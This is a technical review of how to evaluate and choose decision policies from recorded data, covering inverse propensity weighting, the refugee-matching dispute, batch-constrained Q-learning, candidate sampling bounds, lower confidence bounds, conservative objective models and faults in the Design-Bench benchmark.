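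Inverse propensity weighting does without an outcome model when evaluating a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each person. It works best on records in which chance decided who received which action, with known probabilities. The analyst keeps only the people who happened to receive the action that the new policy would have given them, and divides each person's outcome by the probability of that action:

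(1/n) Σ_i 1(A_i = g_i) · Y_i / π_i

Here n is the number of people on record, A_i is the action person i received, g_i is the action the new policy would assign them, Y_i is the outcome and π_i is the probability that person i would receive A_i. The term 1(A_i = g_i) equals one when the two actions match and zero otherwise. If one person in ten received the matching action, each person who did counts as ten people.

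This estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right, every action the policy selects had some chance of occurring, and no person's outcome depends on where others went. The analyst must also have chosen the policy without using the outcomes that evaluate it. The seller's price of $10,000 had no chance of occurring, so this method cannot give a valid estimate for it, whereas the decision tree gave $5,500.

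The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. If 1,000 refugees were each equally likely to go to any of 43 cities, only about 23 would have gone to the city that a new policy picks for them. If about a third of those 23 found work, the standard error would be around ten percentage points. Augmented weighting reduces the noise by starting from a model's predictions and using the matching records to correct them. If the assignment probabilities are right, a poor model makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

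Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested these methods on rules that treat the highest-scoring fraction of a population. Replacing the true probabilities with estimates harmed plain weighting more than any other factor in the study did. The share of settings with a bias above 10% rose from about 6% to between 37% and 63% for that method, while augmented weighting was almost unaffected. Li simulated the assignment records in a way that made the probabilities hard to estimate, so the harm may be smaller with real records.

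Li also found that the benefit of splitting the data depends on which step uses separate data. On eight test problems with known effects, learning and evaluating a policy on the same data produced estimates that were too high. Fitting only the outcome model on separate data increased this bias by 16% to 36%, while learning the policy on separate data reduced it by 58% to 92%. However, the latter procedure learns a different policy for each part of the data, so it estimates the value of the learning method, which may differ from the value of the one policy a firm intends to use.

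### Bias that a fresh sample reproduces

Sample splitting removes errors that arise by chance in one sample. Bastani and colleagues show that a model can also make errors that every sample would reproduce. Of the 53 *Management Science* papers that relied on a model's prediction, 25 defended the prediction by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability. Only five corrected for selection at all. Two constructions show how an accurate and stable model can still mislead.

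The first uses a model of the wrong shape. Suppose a treatment's benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at a dose of 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data on doses spread evenly from 0 to 1, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6, but it never turns down, so the argmax is a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help, because each half produces the same line. A Bayesian who considered only straight lines would do no better, because realizability fails.

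In the second construction, the analyst's model can represent the truth exactly. Refugees go to city A or city B, and a refugee with characteristic x has the same expected outcome, b·x, in both, where b is positive and x averages zero. The analyst's model has one coefficient for the general effect of x and another for any extra effect of x in B. Because almost all past refugees went to B, the analyst can tell from the records that the two coefficients add up to b, but the records contain very little information about how to divide b between them. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, sets each coefficient to b/2.

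The fitted model correctly predicts b·x in city B but predicts b·x/2 in city A. For refugees with a negative x, the predicted outcome is half as bad in A as in B, so the model recommends A. The predicted gain averages about 0.2b per refugee, but the true gain is zero. A model fitted to a second sample would also halve the coefficient in A, so it would appear to confirm the false gain.

This is an awkward case for the Bayesian correction because ridge regression is itself a form of shrinkage. It gives the posterior mean for a prior in which the coefficients are independent, normal and centred on zero. The prediction for city A would be right on average across the situations this prior describes, but it is wrong in this one, and more records from city B would not reveal the error.

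Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop in the first example is unlikely in practice, but they argue that problems with many variables have far more combinations that occur rarely, and a model can be wrong about these without losing much overall accuracy. In the second example, enough refugees in city A would eventually remove the bias.

### The refugee-matching dispute

Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in American cities to see how large such errors could be in a realistic problem. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the city, so when every city is full, moving people between cities changes who finds work but not how many are expected to. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 more among 43 cities, and repeated the assignment 250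 times.

Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee matching in a setting where no assignment could raise employment. The method they copied from a well-known 2018 study still predicted a rise of around 60%, which is within the range of 22% to 75% that published studies of refugee matching had reported. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data reduced the false gain for this method, but it remained large, and for a penalised logistic regression it did not shrink. Inverse propensity weighting was right on average, but individual estimates varied too much to be useful. Bastani and colleagues stress that the simulation shows how easily the usual evaluation can produce a false gain, and that it leaves open whether refugee matching works.

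They had sent their criticism to the 2018 study's researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded by re-evaluating the original assignments with real outcomes. The data came from an American resettlement agency whose past placements, they argue, were unrelated to refugees' job prospects once recorded characteristics are taken into account. The actual employment rate was 33.7%, and their main estimates of the gain from matching were:

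| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own prediction | 13.2 | not given |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented weighting with location-specific match rates | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |

Other versions of this analysis pooled the smallest cities or estimated the assignment probabilities. Across all versions, the weighted estimates ranged from 9.6 to 20.7 points, while the model predicted 12.5 to 13.2. A second analysis with newer data and different models gave weighted estimates of 1.6 to 19.7 points, against predictions of 6.5 to 8.4. All 30 weighted estimates are positive, but six of their intervals extend below zero, and the estimates are far from independent because they reuse much of the same data.

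This is fairly good evidence that matching would raise employment. It is weaker evidence that the model's prediction was not inflated, because an interval from −4.5 to 23.6 is compatible with a true gain of 13 points or half that. Smoothing can evidently push the estimate either way. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models smooth out differences between cities and so understate the benefit of a good match, but similar models produced large false gains in the simulation. Bansak and colleagues also note that posterior means from their newer, Bayesian models are right on average if the prior is reasonable, but Demski doubts that anyone can ensure this.

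### Choosing policies whose gains a test can confirm

Those intervals are wide partly because of the policy being evaluated. A policy that departs sharply from past practice matches few records, and the few matches carry large weights. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore account for the later test when choosing the policy. They look for policies with the best compromise between expected gain and expected z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error.

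Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers with steady spending and 1,000 with erratic spending, and has been tossing a coin to choose between two offers for each customer. Always making the better offer would earn an extra $5 per steady customer and $10 per erratic one. In the weighted estimate, each steady customer contributes noise with a standard deviation of $50, and each erratic customer $500. Switching everyone to the better offer has an expected gain of $15,000, but the standard error is about $15,900, so the expected z-score is only 0.94. Switching only the steady customers has an expected gain of $5,000 with a standard error of about $1,600, which raises the expected z-score to 3.2, above the usual threshold of about 2.

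The policy with the highest expected z-score is a slight variation on this. It always makes the better offer to steady customers and makes it to erratic ones 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues prove that the general solution is a policy of this kind, which assigns some people by chance and keeps noisy cases close to past practice. Raising the expected gain above that of the policy with the highest z-score requires accepting a lower z-score, so the decision-maker has to choose a balance between the two.

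In practice the shop would have to predict the gains and the noise with a model, which could be wrong. It would then test the chosen policy by inverse propensity weighting on records whose outcomes it hadn't used to choose the policy. If the model's errors have led to a bad policy, the policy will probably fail the test, which is much better than a false gain that looks precise. This protection reduces the shop's expected gain by almost $10,000. The shop also can't consider an offer that no customer has received, because the records contain no outcomes for testing it.

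## The case for choosing among sampled feasible candidates

Because the shop can't consider an untried offer, it also avoids the model's worst overestimates, which tend to be for actions far from the data. If a decision-maker scores only familiar actions, the outcome model needs to be roughly right only about the few it compares, and can be wrong about almost every other possible action.

The procedure has five steps:

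1. Build a candidate sampler, either by training a model to imitate the recorded actions or by writing rules that propose actions.
2. Draw N actions from it for the situation at hand.
3. Discard the infeasible ones.
4. Score the rest with the outcome model.
5. Take the action with the highest score.

The seller did this with five past prices. The last step is still an argmax, but over a handful of plausible actions instead of every action the decision-maker can describe. If no candidate passes the feasibility check, the decision-maker draws again or takes a default action.

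### How far the choice can stray from the sampler

Let μ be the sampler's probability distribution over actions, and let B be a set of actions that the model badly overvalues. In the worst case, every action in B outscores every action outside it. Even then, the decision-maker can choose from B only if at least one of the N draws lands there. If the draws are independent,

P(choice in B) ≤ 1 − (1 − μ(B))^N ≤ N · μ(B)

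If μ(B) is 0.001, the risk is at most about 1% with ten candidates and 63% with a thousand, whereas an exhaustive search would choose from B every time. The simpler bound, Nμ(B), is almost exact when it is small, but it reaches 100% at N = 1,000.

The calculation does not depend on the size of the errors in B, because an action overvalued by a million dollars is no more likely to enter the pool than one overvalued by a hundred. The decision-maker also does not need to know which actions are in B. This is an advantage over the Bayesian correction, whose result could depend on a 1% probability that the decision-maker could not check against any record.

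The same reasoning applies to any single action. Let π_N(a) be the probability that the procedure ends by choosing a. Each of the N draws has probability μ(a) of being a, and a draw can at best be certain to win, so

π_N(a) ≤ N · μ(a)

The density ratio π_N(a)/μ(a) never exceeds N, so choosing the best of ten candidates can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was under the sampler. A similar cap underlies the quantilizer, a rule that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution.

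A standard measure of the overall departure from the sampler is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ_a π(a) · ln(π(a)/μ(a))

This is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the actions that π chooses. It is zero when π and μ are identical and infinite when π can choose an action that μ never produces.

To calculate it for the best of N draws, suppose that no two actions have the same score, and let F(a) be the probability that a random draw scores below a. If a is one of the N draws, it beats the other N − 1 with probability F(a)^(N−1), so

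π_N(a) = N · F(a)^(N−1) · μ(a)

The logarithm of the density ratio is then ln N + (N − 1) ln F(a). For a single draw, F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws it has density N·F^(N−1), and the average of ln F is −1/N. Hence

KL(π_N‖μ) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

When scores can tie, this expression is an upper bound on the divergence. If we attach a random number to each draw and use it to break ties, the formula holds exactly for the pair of action and number. Ignoring the number can only reduce the divergence.

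The exact density ratio also gives a bound on the disappointment in terms of the model's ordinary accuracy. Let r be the model's root-mean-square error over the actions that the sampler produces. The average error at the chosen action is the average, under μ, of the error multiplied by the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most r times the root-mean-square density ratio, N/√(2N − 1).

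| N | Greatest risk of choosing from B, if μ(B) = 0.001 | KL divergence | Greatest expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0 r |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.40 | 2.3 r |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.62 | 7.1 r |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.91 | 22.4 r |

The limits in the last column are higher than the inflation from normal errors because they hold for any error distribution, including those with the rare, very large errors that make exhaustive search dangerous.

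The slow growth of the KL divergence is little reassurance, because the formula contains only N and so gives the same value for an accurate model and a useless one. The divergence measures how strongly the procedure selects, and the selection may favour true value or error.

The upper bound of Nμ(B) still holds after discarding infeasible draws, because the chosen action must still be one of the original N. Drawing until N feasible candidates are available weakens the bound, because the candidates then come from μ conditioned on feasibility. If half of the original draws are infeasible, this can double the probability that a candidate falls in B.

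### What the sampler has to get right

These limits are useful only if μ(B) is small, the candidates are feasible and N is modest. The usual reason to expect a small μ(B) is that the sampler matches the data. An analyst can measure the model's average error on recorded actions left out of its training. If the model overestimates those actions by $1 on average, counting underestimates as zero, it can overestimate at most 1% of them by $100 or more. This is evidence about the candidates only if they come from the same distribution as the records.

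Drawing past actions at random guarantees a match when the situation is always the same. But a robot with several joints may never be in exactly the same position twice, so there may be no past actions for its present situation. It then needs a learned sampler that generalises from similar situations, and the sampler can do this badly.

*GEM* describes a common way for this to happen. If people handle a situation in two distinct ways and the sampler can represent only a single peak, the fitted peak may lie between them, where there is little data. Suppose half of drivers pass a parked lorry about 2 metres to the left of its centre and half about 2 metres to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres on each side. Fewer than one in 2,000 drivers come within a metre of the centre. A single normal distribution fitted to these records has its mean at the centre of the lorry and a standard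 deviation of about 2 metres, so 38% of its proposals fall within a metre of the centre. At least one of ten candidates will almost certainly fall there. The outcome model also has almost no records there, so it could give a collision the highest score.

*GEM* avoids this by using a mixture of several normal distributions, which can put a peak on each side of the lorry. In 18 standard data sets, the mixture fitted the recorded actions better than its most heavily weighted component did alone. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a single distribution fitted to all the data would have done better than a component fitted as part of the mixture. *GEM* also trains its sampler to favour actions with high estimated values, so the sampler no longer matches the records exactly. *GEM* therefore uses a separate model of the recorded actions to judge how typical each candidate is.

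A sampler can also produce feasible actions that are unlike the data. In *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions*, Theile, Bernardini and colleagues (2024) consider machines whose actions a program can check for feasibility. They criticise the usual ways of handling an infeasible proposal. Replacing it with a safe default usually ignores the objective. Drawing again may never produce a feasible action if the sampler is too narrow. Moving to the nearest feasible action can be a poor choice, because similar actions can have very different results. They instead train a generator to produce all feasible actions with equal probability, even when these form separate groups, as they do around the lorry.

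Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues later trained an agent to choose among the generated actions (*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, 2024). They tested it on a robot arm surrounded by obstacles, with an exact feasibility check, and on a path-planning problem, with an approximate one. Their method outperformed methods that penalise violations and one that replaces an infeasible action with the nearest feasible one, especially when the check was approximate.

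Their sampler deliberately gives no preference to familiar actions. This does little harm in their experiments because the agent tries its choices and learns from the results. But a decision-maker with only a fixed set of records would face the extrapolation problem again, since most feasible actions may never have been taken.

Imitating good decisions can also conflict with producing a useful pool of candidates. Suppose one sampler proposes five actions each worth 8, and another proposes four worth nothing and one worth 10. The first sampler's average proposal is far better, but a decision-maker who can identify the best candidate should prefer the second. Ahmad, Lelis and Bowling (2020), in *Marginal Utility for Planning in Continuous or Large Discrete Action Spaces*, therefore trained a generator by rewarding each proposal for how much it improves on the best of the earlier ones. For choosing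 shots in simulated curling, this worked better than sampling from a policy trained to play well or using hand-written proposals.

A curling simulator supplied the results of the shots in that study. A sampler trained in the same way on the scores of a learned outcome model would learn to propose whatever the model overvalues. The limit of Nμ(B) would still hold, but μ(B) could be close to one.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

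Researchers have developed this remedy furthest in offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, to choose a series of actions that earns a high total reward. In the offline version, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out during training.

Many such agents learn a function Q(x, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation x and choosing well afterwards. For each recorded action, with reward r and next situation x′, training moves the estimate towards

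r + γ · max_{a′} Q(x′, a′)

where γ is a number slightly below one that gives later rewards less weight. The records supply r and x′, but the maximum runs over every possible next action, including those that nobody took in x′.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, explain how this makes errors build up. Maximising tends to select an unfamiliar action with an inflated estimate. That estimate becomes part of the training target for the previous situation, whose estimate then feeds into the one before it. If each maximisation adds an overestimate of 1, the accumulated error E satisfies E = γ(E + 1). With γ = 0.99, E is 99. An agent that can act would try the overvalued action, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot try it. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error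 Reduction* also attributes the instability of these methods to actions outside the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues propose batch-constrained Q-learning as a remedy. In its simplest form, it takes the maximum only over actions recorded in situation x′. They prove that this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions if each action always has the same result in a given situation and the records include every situation that a recorded action leads to, unless the task ends there. The resulting policy is at least as good as the one that produced the records. The guarantee fails when results depend on chance, because a few records can misrepresent the probabilities.

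A robot's situations and actions rarely recur exactly, so the practical version uses a learned sampler. It has four parts:

- a neural network that generates actions resembling those recorded in similar situations
- a second network that shifts each proposed action slightly to raise its estimated value
- two value networks, which the training target combines with more weight on the lower estimate
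- a rule that picks the shifted action with the highest estimated value

With one candidate and no shift, the agent imitates the records. As the number of candidates and the permitted shift grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, which maximises over all actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested it on simulated robots against an established algorithm, DDPG, which trains a network to output the action with the highest estimated value. They first ran DDPG on three sets of records for a hopping robot. The first contained a million steps of varied behaviour from an agent in training, and the second contained a million steps from an expert agent. For the third, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same records, but only one of them controlled the robot.

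The agent that did not control the robot did much worse in every trial, although both agents used the same algorithm and data. It came to prefer actions that the controlling agent had not tried, and no new data corrected this preference. In the other two cases, DDPG also performed worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With expert data, it soon switched from the expert's actions to others that it wrongly estimated to be better.

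In all three tests, batch-constrained Q-learning matched or beat the agent that had produced the records, and its value estimates remained stable. It did the same in a fourth test with 100,000 steps from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise. Plain imitation was better only when the records came from an expert without the added randomness and noise.

This is good evidence for restricting the search, because DDPG is close to an unrestricted maximiser and failed on the same records. However, some of the stability may come not from the restriction but from giving more weight to the lower of two value estimates, which is a mild form of pessimism.

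The limit of Nμ(B) also offers less protection in a long task than in a single decision. A robot that samples ten candidates for each of 1,000 decisions draws 10,000 actions. If μ(B) is 0.001, about ten of these will be badly overvalued, and in the worst case the robot will choose nearly all of them.

### From batch constraints to better samplers

Later work changed how the restriction works. When there are only a few possible actions, the agent can score them all and exclude those that are rare in the records. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version of batch-constrained Q-learning for such problems and tested it on several Atari games. This version outperformed the earlier algorithms, which had done worse than the policy that produced the records.

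*BCRLSP* (2022) applied this version to choosing promotions for individual customers. An action qualifies only if its relative probability in past behaviour exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of one gives imitation. Unlike sampling, this rule always excludes rare actions, so the risk of choosing one does not grow with the number of candidates, but it also excludes rare actions that are good.

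*EMaQ* (2020) simplifies the original method for continuous actions by removing the network that shifts each proposal. It argues that the shift is unnecessary if the sampler is accurate and draws enough candidates. Removing the shift also restores the cap on the density ratio, because a shifted action is no longer a draw from μ and may be one that μ would never have produced. The number of candidates alone then determines how far the agent departs from the records. One candidate gives the value of past behaviour, and adding more moves the estimate towards ordinary Q-learning.

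This simplification makes the quality of the sampler more important. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) trains its sampler by adding random noise to recorded actions and teaching a network to estimate the noise. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a plausible action by gradually removing the noise. Such a model can represent many separate peaks, so it is less likely to propose driving into the lorry. A separate network estimates the value of each candidate.

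*GEM* trains its value estimates in much the same way as an earlier method, IQL, so IQL is a useful comparison. On a standard scale where higher is better, *GEM* averaged 89.65 in simulated walking and running tasks, against 81.63 for IQL. In one group of mazes, *GEM* averaged 66.28 and IQL 57.17. In another, the averages were 88.93 and 46.23. IQL did better in two of the 18 tasks. *GEM*'s gains come from its whole method of choosing an action, including its pessimism and its preference for typical actions, so we can't tell from them how much sampling contributed.

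Sampling is sometimes used to save computation rather than to restrict the choice. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, by Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, extends MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game or task and plans with it. Because some problems have too many actions to examine, the extended method samples a small set of them, then reweights the results to remove the effect of the sampler's preferences. As the sample grows, the method converges to the policy it would have found by considering every action.

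Hubert and colleagues thus treat the difference between sampled and complete search as an error to eliminate, whereas batch-constrained methods rely on it for protection. Both positions make sense, because MuZero keeps playing and can learn that an action is worse than predicted. It therefore eventually corrects the mistakes a wider search introduces, which an offline agent cannot do.

### Hard limits in operations research

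Operations researchers usually restrict a search with explicit constraints instead of a sampler. If the constraints are known, a solver can enforce them exactly, whereas sampling candidates and discarding the infeasible ones may waste most of the draws. Explicit constraints are harder to use when they depend on something the decision-maker has to predict.

In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) give the example of planning delivery routes before customers' demands are known. Overestimating demand wastes capacity, but underestimating it can produce a route that the vehicles cannot complete. They therefore train the prediction model with two penalties, one for predictions that make an infeasible plan look feasible and one for predictions that rule out the best plan. A single weight lets the decision-maker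 choose how much performance to give up for a better chance of feasibility.

A decision that was feasible in the past may not be feasible today. For example, a schedule of power stations that met last week's demand may leave people without electricity in a cold spell. Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* that optimal decisions often lie at the edge of what the constraints allow, so a small error can make them infeasible. Even a rule that satisfies every constraint in the training cases can break one in a new case.

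Their remedy requires the rule to satisfy each constraint with a chosen probability under every distribution of cases sufficiently close to the observed one. They tested it on scheduling power stations and allocating staff. The extra caution could raise operating costs when the new cases resembled the training cases, but when they differed, it greatly reduced unmet demand and lowered total costs by up to 76.5%, compared with a model trained to imitate optimal decisions. A candidate sampler needs similar care, because a proposal that was feasible when recorded may not be feasible in the present situation.

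Another kind of hard limit confines the search to the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of recorded actions:

{ Σ_i λ_i a_i : λ_i ≥ 0, Σ_i λ_i = 1 }

Zhu and Burer imposed this limit when they required the eight avocado prices to be a weighted average of recorded price combinations (a point in their convex hull). This is stricter than limiting each price to its recorded range. Suppose two rival brands have always charged the same price, anywhere from $2 to $4. Separate ranges would allow one brand to charge $2 while the other charges $4, a combination far from any record, whereas a weighted average of the records always gives both brands the same price.

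If every recorded action satisfies a linear constraint, such as a budget, so does every weighted average of them (their convex hull), provided the constraint hasn't changed. This isn't true of many other constraints. Driving straight into the lorry is halfway between passing it on the left and passing it on the right, so it is in the convex hull of safe actions, but a good sampler would almost never propose it.

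A convex hull also does not depend on how common each action is. Suppose 10,000 recorded prices lie between $60 and $100, and a typing error adds one of $1,000. The hull now extends to $1,000, and a solver can search all of it. A sampler that draws ten past prices at random has only a 0.1% chance of including the error. But within the hull, the solver can combine the strengths of several recorded actions in ways no one has tried, which a sampler limited to past actions cannot do.

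### A negotiating agent with four candidates

Language allows so many possible actions that almost any practical method has to propose candidates. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) built an outcome model for conversations, the Distributional Social World Model. It predicts several possible replies to a proposed message, with a probability and expected outcomes for each.

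They illustrate the calculation with a seller who can offer a product for $90 or $80. If the buyer accepts the higher price with probability 0.6 and the lower with probability 0.9, the expected revenues are $54 and $72. A model that predicted only the most likely reply would predict acceptance at both prices, so it would recommend $90.

To create training data, Pham and colleagues repeatedly returned a simulated conversation to the same point, made the same move and recorded 50 responses. They grouped similar responses and trained a small language model to predict the groups, their probabilities and their average outcomes.

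At each turn, another language model acts as the sampler and proposes up to four actions. Software removes invalid and duplicate proposals, and the outcome model evaluates the rest. If there are constraints, a filter removes any action whose predicted violation is more than slightly above the lowest available. It then removes any action that another matches or beats on every objective and constraint, and beats on at least one. The sampler chooses from the remaining actions, and the software carries out its choice unchanged.

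One test environment was a negotiation between a customer and a business. When the agent played the customer, its average utility was:

| Method | Customer utility |
|---|---|
| Acting without a choice of candidates | 179.98 |
| Choosing among candidates without predictions | 195.46 |
| Predicting one reply per candidate | 206.05 |
| Averaging 30 separately predicted replies per candidate | 255.56 |
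| Distributional Social World Model | 272.82 |

The full method gained about 40% over choosing among candidates without predictions. Most of that gain depended on the quality of the predictions, since a model that predicted a single reply improved the result by only 5%. The test used different language models from those that generated the training data, so the method tolerated some mismatch between the sampler and the records. Pham and colleagues simulated all the other parties and did not test the method with people.

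They also tried replacing the language model's final choice with the eligible action of highest predicted utility. In the negotiation, this gave the same average of 272.82. The agent's payoff was the only objective, so the filter had already removed every action with less than the highest predicted payoff, usually leaving only one. Without the filter, the language model could pick a lower-scoring action, and the average fell to 263.20. Taking the top scorer evidently worked well with so few candidates.

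In the other four environments, automatic selection had a lower average score than letting the language model choose. On a test of whether characters achieve their social goals, for example, it scored 7.96 out of 10, compared with 8.21 for the language model. In one of the four, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The language model also saw descriptions of the likely replies, so its advantage may come from that extra information rather than from any harm caused by maximising.

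Pham and colleagues' experiment shows that proposing, scoring and selecting can work well, but it does not isolate the benefit of restricting the candidates because it did not compare the method with an unrestricted search using the same outcome model. With four draws, the procedure can make a badly overvalued message at most four times as likely as it was under the language model. To find out how much this limit helped, Pham and colleagues would have had to let a search write any message that raised the predicted utility and then measure what the customer received.

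## The case for penalising uncertain predictions

Scoring only sampled candidates rules out unfamiliar actions, even when the outcome model's high predictions for them are well founded. A pessimistic method leaves the search unrestricted but lowers the scores of actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. It can still choose an action far from the data, but only if a cautious estimate of that action's value is higher than those of the alternatives.

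### Lower confidence bounds

The cautious estimate usually comes from an ensemble, which is a set of models fitted to the same records with different random seeds, samples or forms. Let m(a) be the average of their predictions for action a, and s(a) the standard deviation. The lower confidence bound is

L(a) = m(a) − λ · s(a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the seller fits five demand models and uses them to compare two prices:

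| Price | Predicted revenue from the five models | m | s | L with λ = 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | $54, $55, $56, $57, $58 | $56 | $1.41 | $54.59 | $56.25 |
| $120 | $36, $60, $66, $66, $72 | $60 | $12.59 | $47.41 | $36.00 |

The average prediction favours $120, but the models disagree much more about that price, so any λ above about 0.36 reverses the ranking. With λ = 1 the seller makes the right choice, although the score for $120 is still $11 too high. That score becomes a true lower bound only when λ reaches about 1.9.

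If every score is a true lower bound, the decision-maker has a guarantee. Let v(a) be the true value of action a, suppose that L(a) ≤ v(a) for every action searched, and let c be the action with the highest L. Then for any action a,

v(c) ≥ L(c) ≥ L(a)

The first inequality holds because L(c) is a lower bound, and the second because c has the highest score. The chosen action is therefore worth at least its score, however wide the search. If b is the best action, the regret, v(b) − v(c), is at most v(b) − L(b). So the regret is small whenever the best action's score is close to its true value, even if the average prediction is very inaccurate for other actions.

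The condition that every bound holds is hard to meet. If each bound has a 95% chance of holding, about 50 in 1,000 will fail, and the argmax favours actions whose bounds have failed. With independent normal errors of known size, a λ of 1.64 gives 95% confidence in one bound, but 95% confidence in all 1,000 requires a λ of about 3.9.

### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, produce low estimates without measuring uncertainty. They train a single neural network f to minimise

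½ · avg_D (f(a) − y)² + α · [avg_μ f(a) − avg_D f(a)]

Here avg_D is an average over the recorded designs, y is a design's recorded result, and avg_μ is an average over designs that the current model probably overvalues. To find these, the training procedure starts from recorded designs and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on f. It then adjusts the network to lower the predictions for the designs it has found and raise those for the recorded designs, which the network would otherwise come to underestimate too. The procedure repeats the search as the network changes, so it keeps finding new overestimates.

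If α is too small, the model still overestimates some designs, and if it is too large, the search does not move beyond the recorded designs. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjusted α automatically so that the average prediction for the designs found exceeded the average prediction for recorded designs by no more than a threshold. They used one threshold for all continuous problems and another for all discrete ones.

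The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions. The guarantee is weaker than the one above. Under smoothness assumptions and with a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs found is no higher than their average true value, but individual designs may still be overvalued.

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from a benchmark that Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) describe in *Design-Bench*. Each task supplies records of past designs. A method proposes 128 new ones, and its score is the value of the best. An "oracle" supplies the values: a simulator for the robot tasks, a table of laboratory measurements for short DNA sequences, and a learned model for some other tasks. The rules forbid using the oracle to tune a method. The normalised scores, averaged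 over eight trials, were:

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a hopping robot (Hopper) | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |
| Body of a four-legged robot (Ant) | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| Body of another four-legged robot (D'Kitty) | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| DNA sequence of length 8 (TF Bind 8) | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.945 |
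| Fluorescent protein (GFP) | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA sequence of length 50 (UTR) | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.699 |

The conservative models averaged 0.985 and plain gradient ascent averaged 0.750. Hopper and Ant account for the whole difference, since the averages on the other five tasks are 0.779 and 0.786 respectively. A simpler form of pessimism, gradient ascent on the lowest prediction from five models, averaged 0.829, no better than the 0.852 for gradient ascent on their mean prediction.

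Trabucco and colleagues also tracked the true value of the designs during the search on Hopper and UTR. Plain gradient ascent found good designs at first and then made them worse, while the conservative model's designs stayed good. This is more direct evidence that the method works as intended, because a designer without access to the oracle can't tell when to stop plain gradient ascent.

### Newer methods and faults in the benchmark

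Newer methods have outperformed conservative objective models. In *Diffusion Large Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026), conservative objective models had an average rank of 10 among 16 methods on four Design-Bench tasks. They scored 0.629 on Ant, far below the 0.944 originally reported.

Conservative models have also lost their lead over gradient ascent in some tests. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods with only the worst 1% of the records on three Design-Bench tasks and three RNA tasks. Conservative models had a worse average rank (6.08) than plain gradient ascent (5.17). They did better on Ant and worse on the other five tasks.

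Fadhel and colleagues' own method came first, with an average rank of 1.33. They argue that a search needs a model with accurate slopes rather than accurate values, because adding a constant to a function doesn't move its peak. Their method learns typical slopes from artificial functions that resemble the records, then adjusts to the real data. The method may find better designs, but a decision-maker who also wants an accurate forecast still needs a model that gets the values right.

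*End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) presents another recent method, which had the best average rank in the paper's own comparison on four Design-Bench tasks. The method relies on a search that tends to keep designs close to the data. It trains a generator on recorded designs to turn a list of targets into a new design, then adjusts the targets while keeping the generator fixed. It then rejects designs that break hard constraints, and keeps the existing design if none are left.

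These rankings depend on the benchmark's scoring, which has several faults. The most important fault for conservative models affects Hopper, the task where they made their largest gain. *ROMO* (2023) found that Hopper's recorded scores disagreed with the oracle's scores for the same designs. The benchmark had applied an oracle meant for normalised inputs to unnormalised ones, so good controllers had mediocre recorded scores. The original gain on Hopper is therefore weak evidence for pessimism.

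*ExPT* (2023) left out Hopper because of the same inconsistency, and the superconductor task because its oracle correlated only weakly with the recorded values. It also left out a drug-design task on which all methods scored nearly the same.

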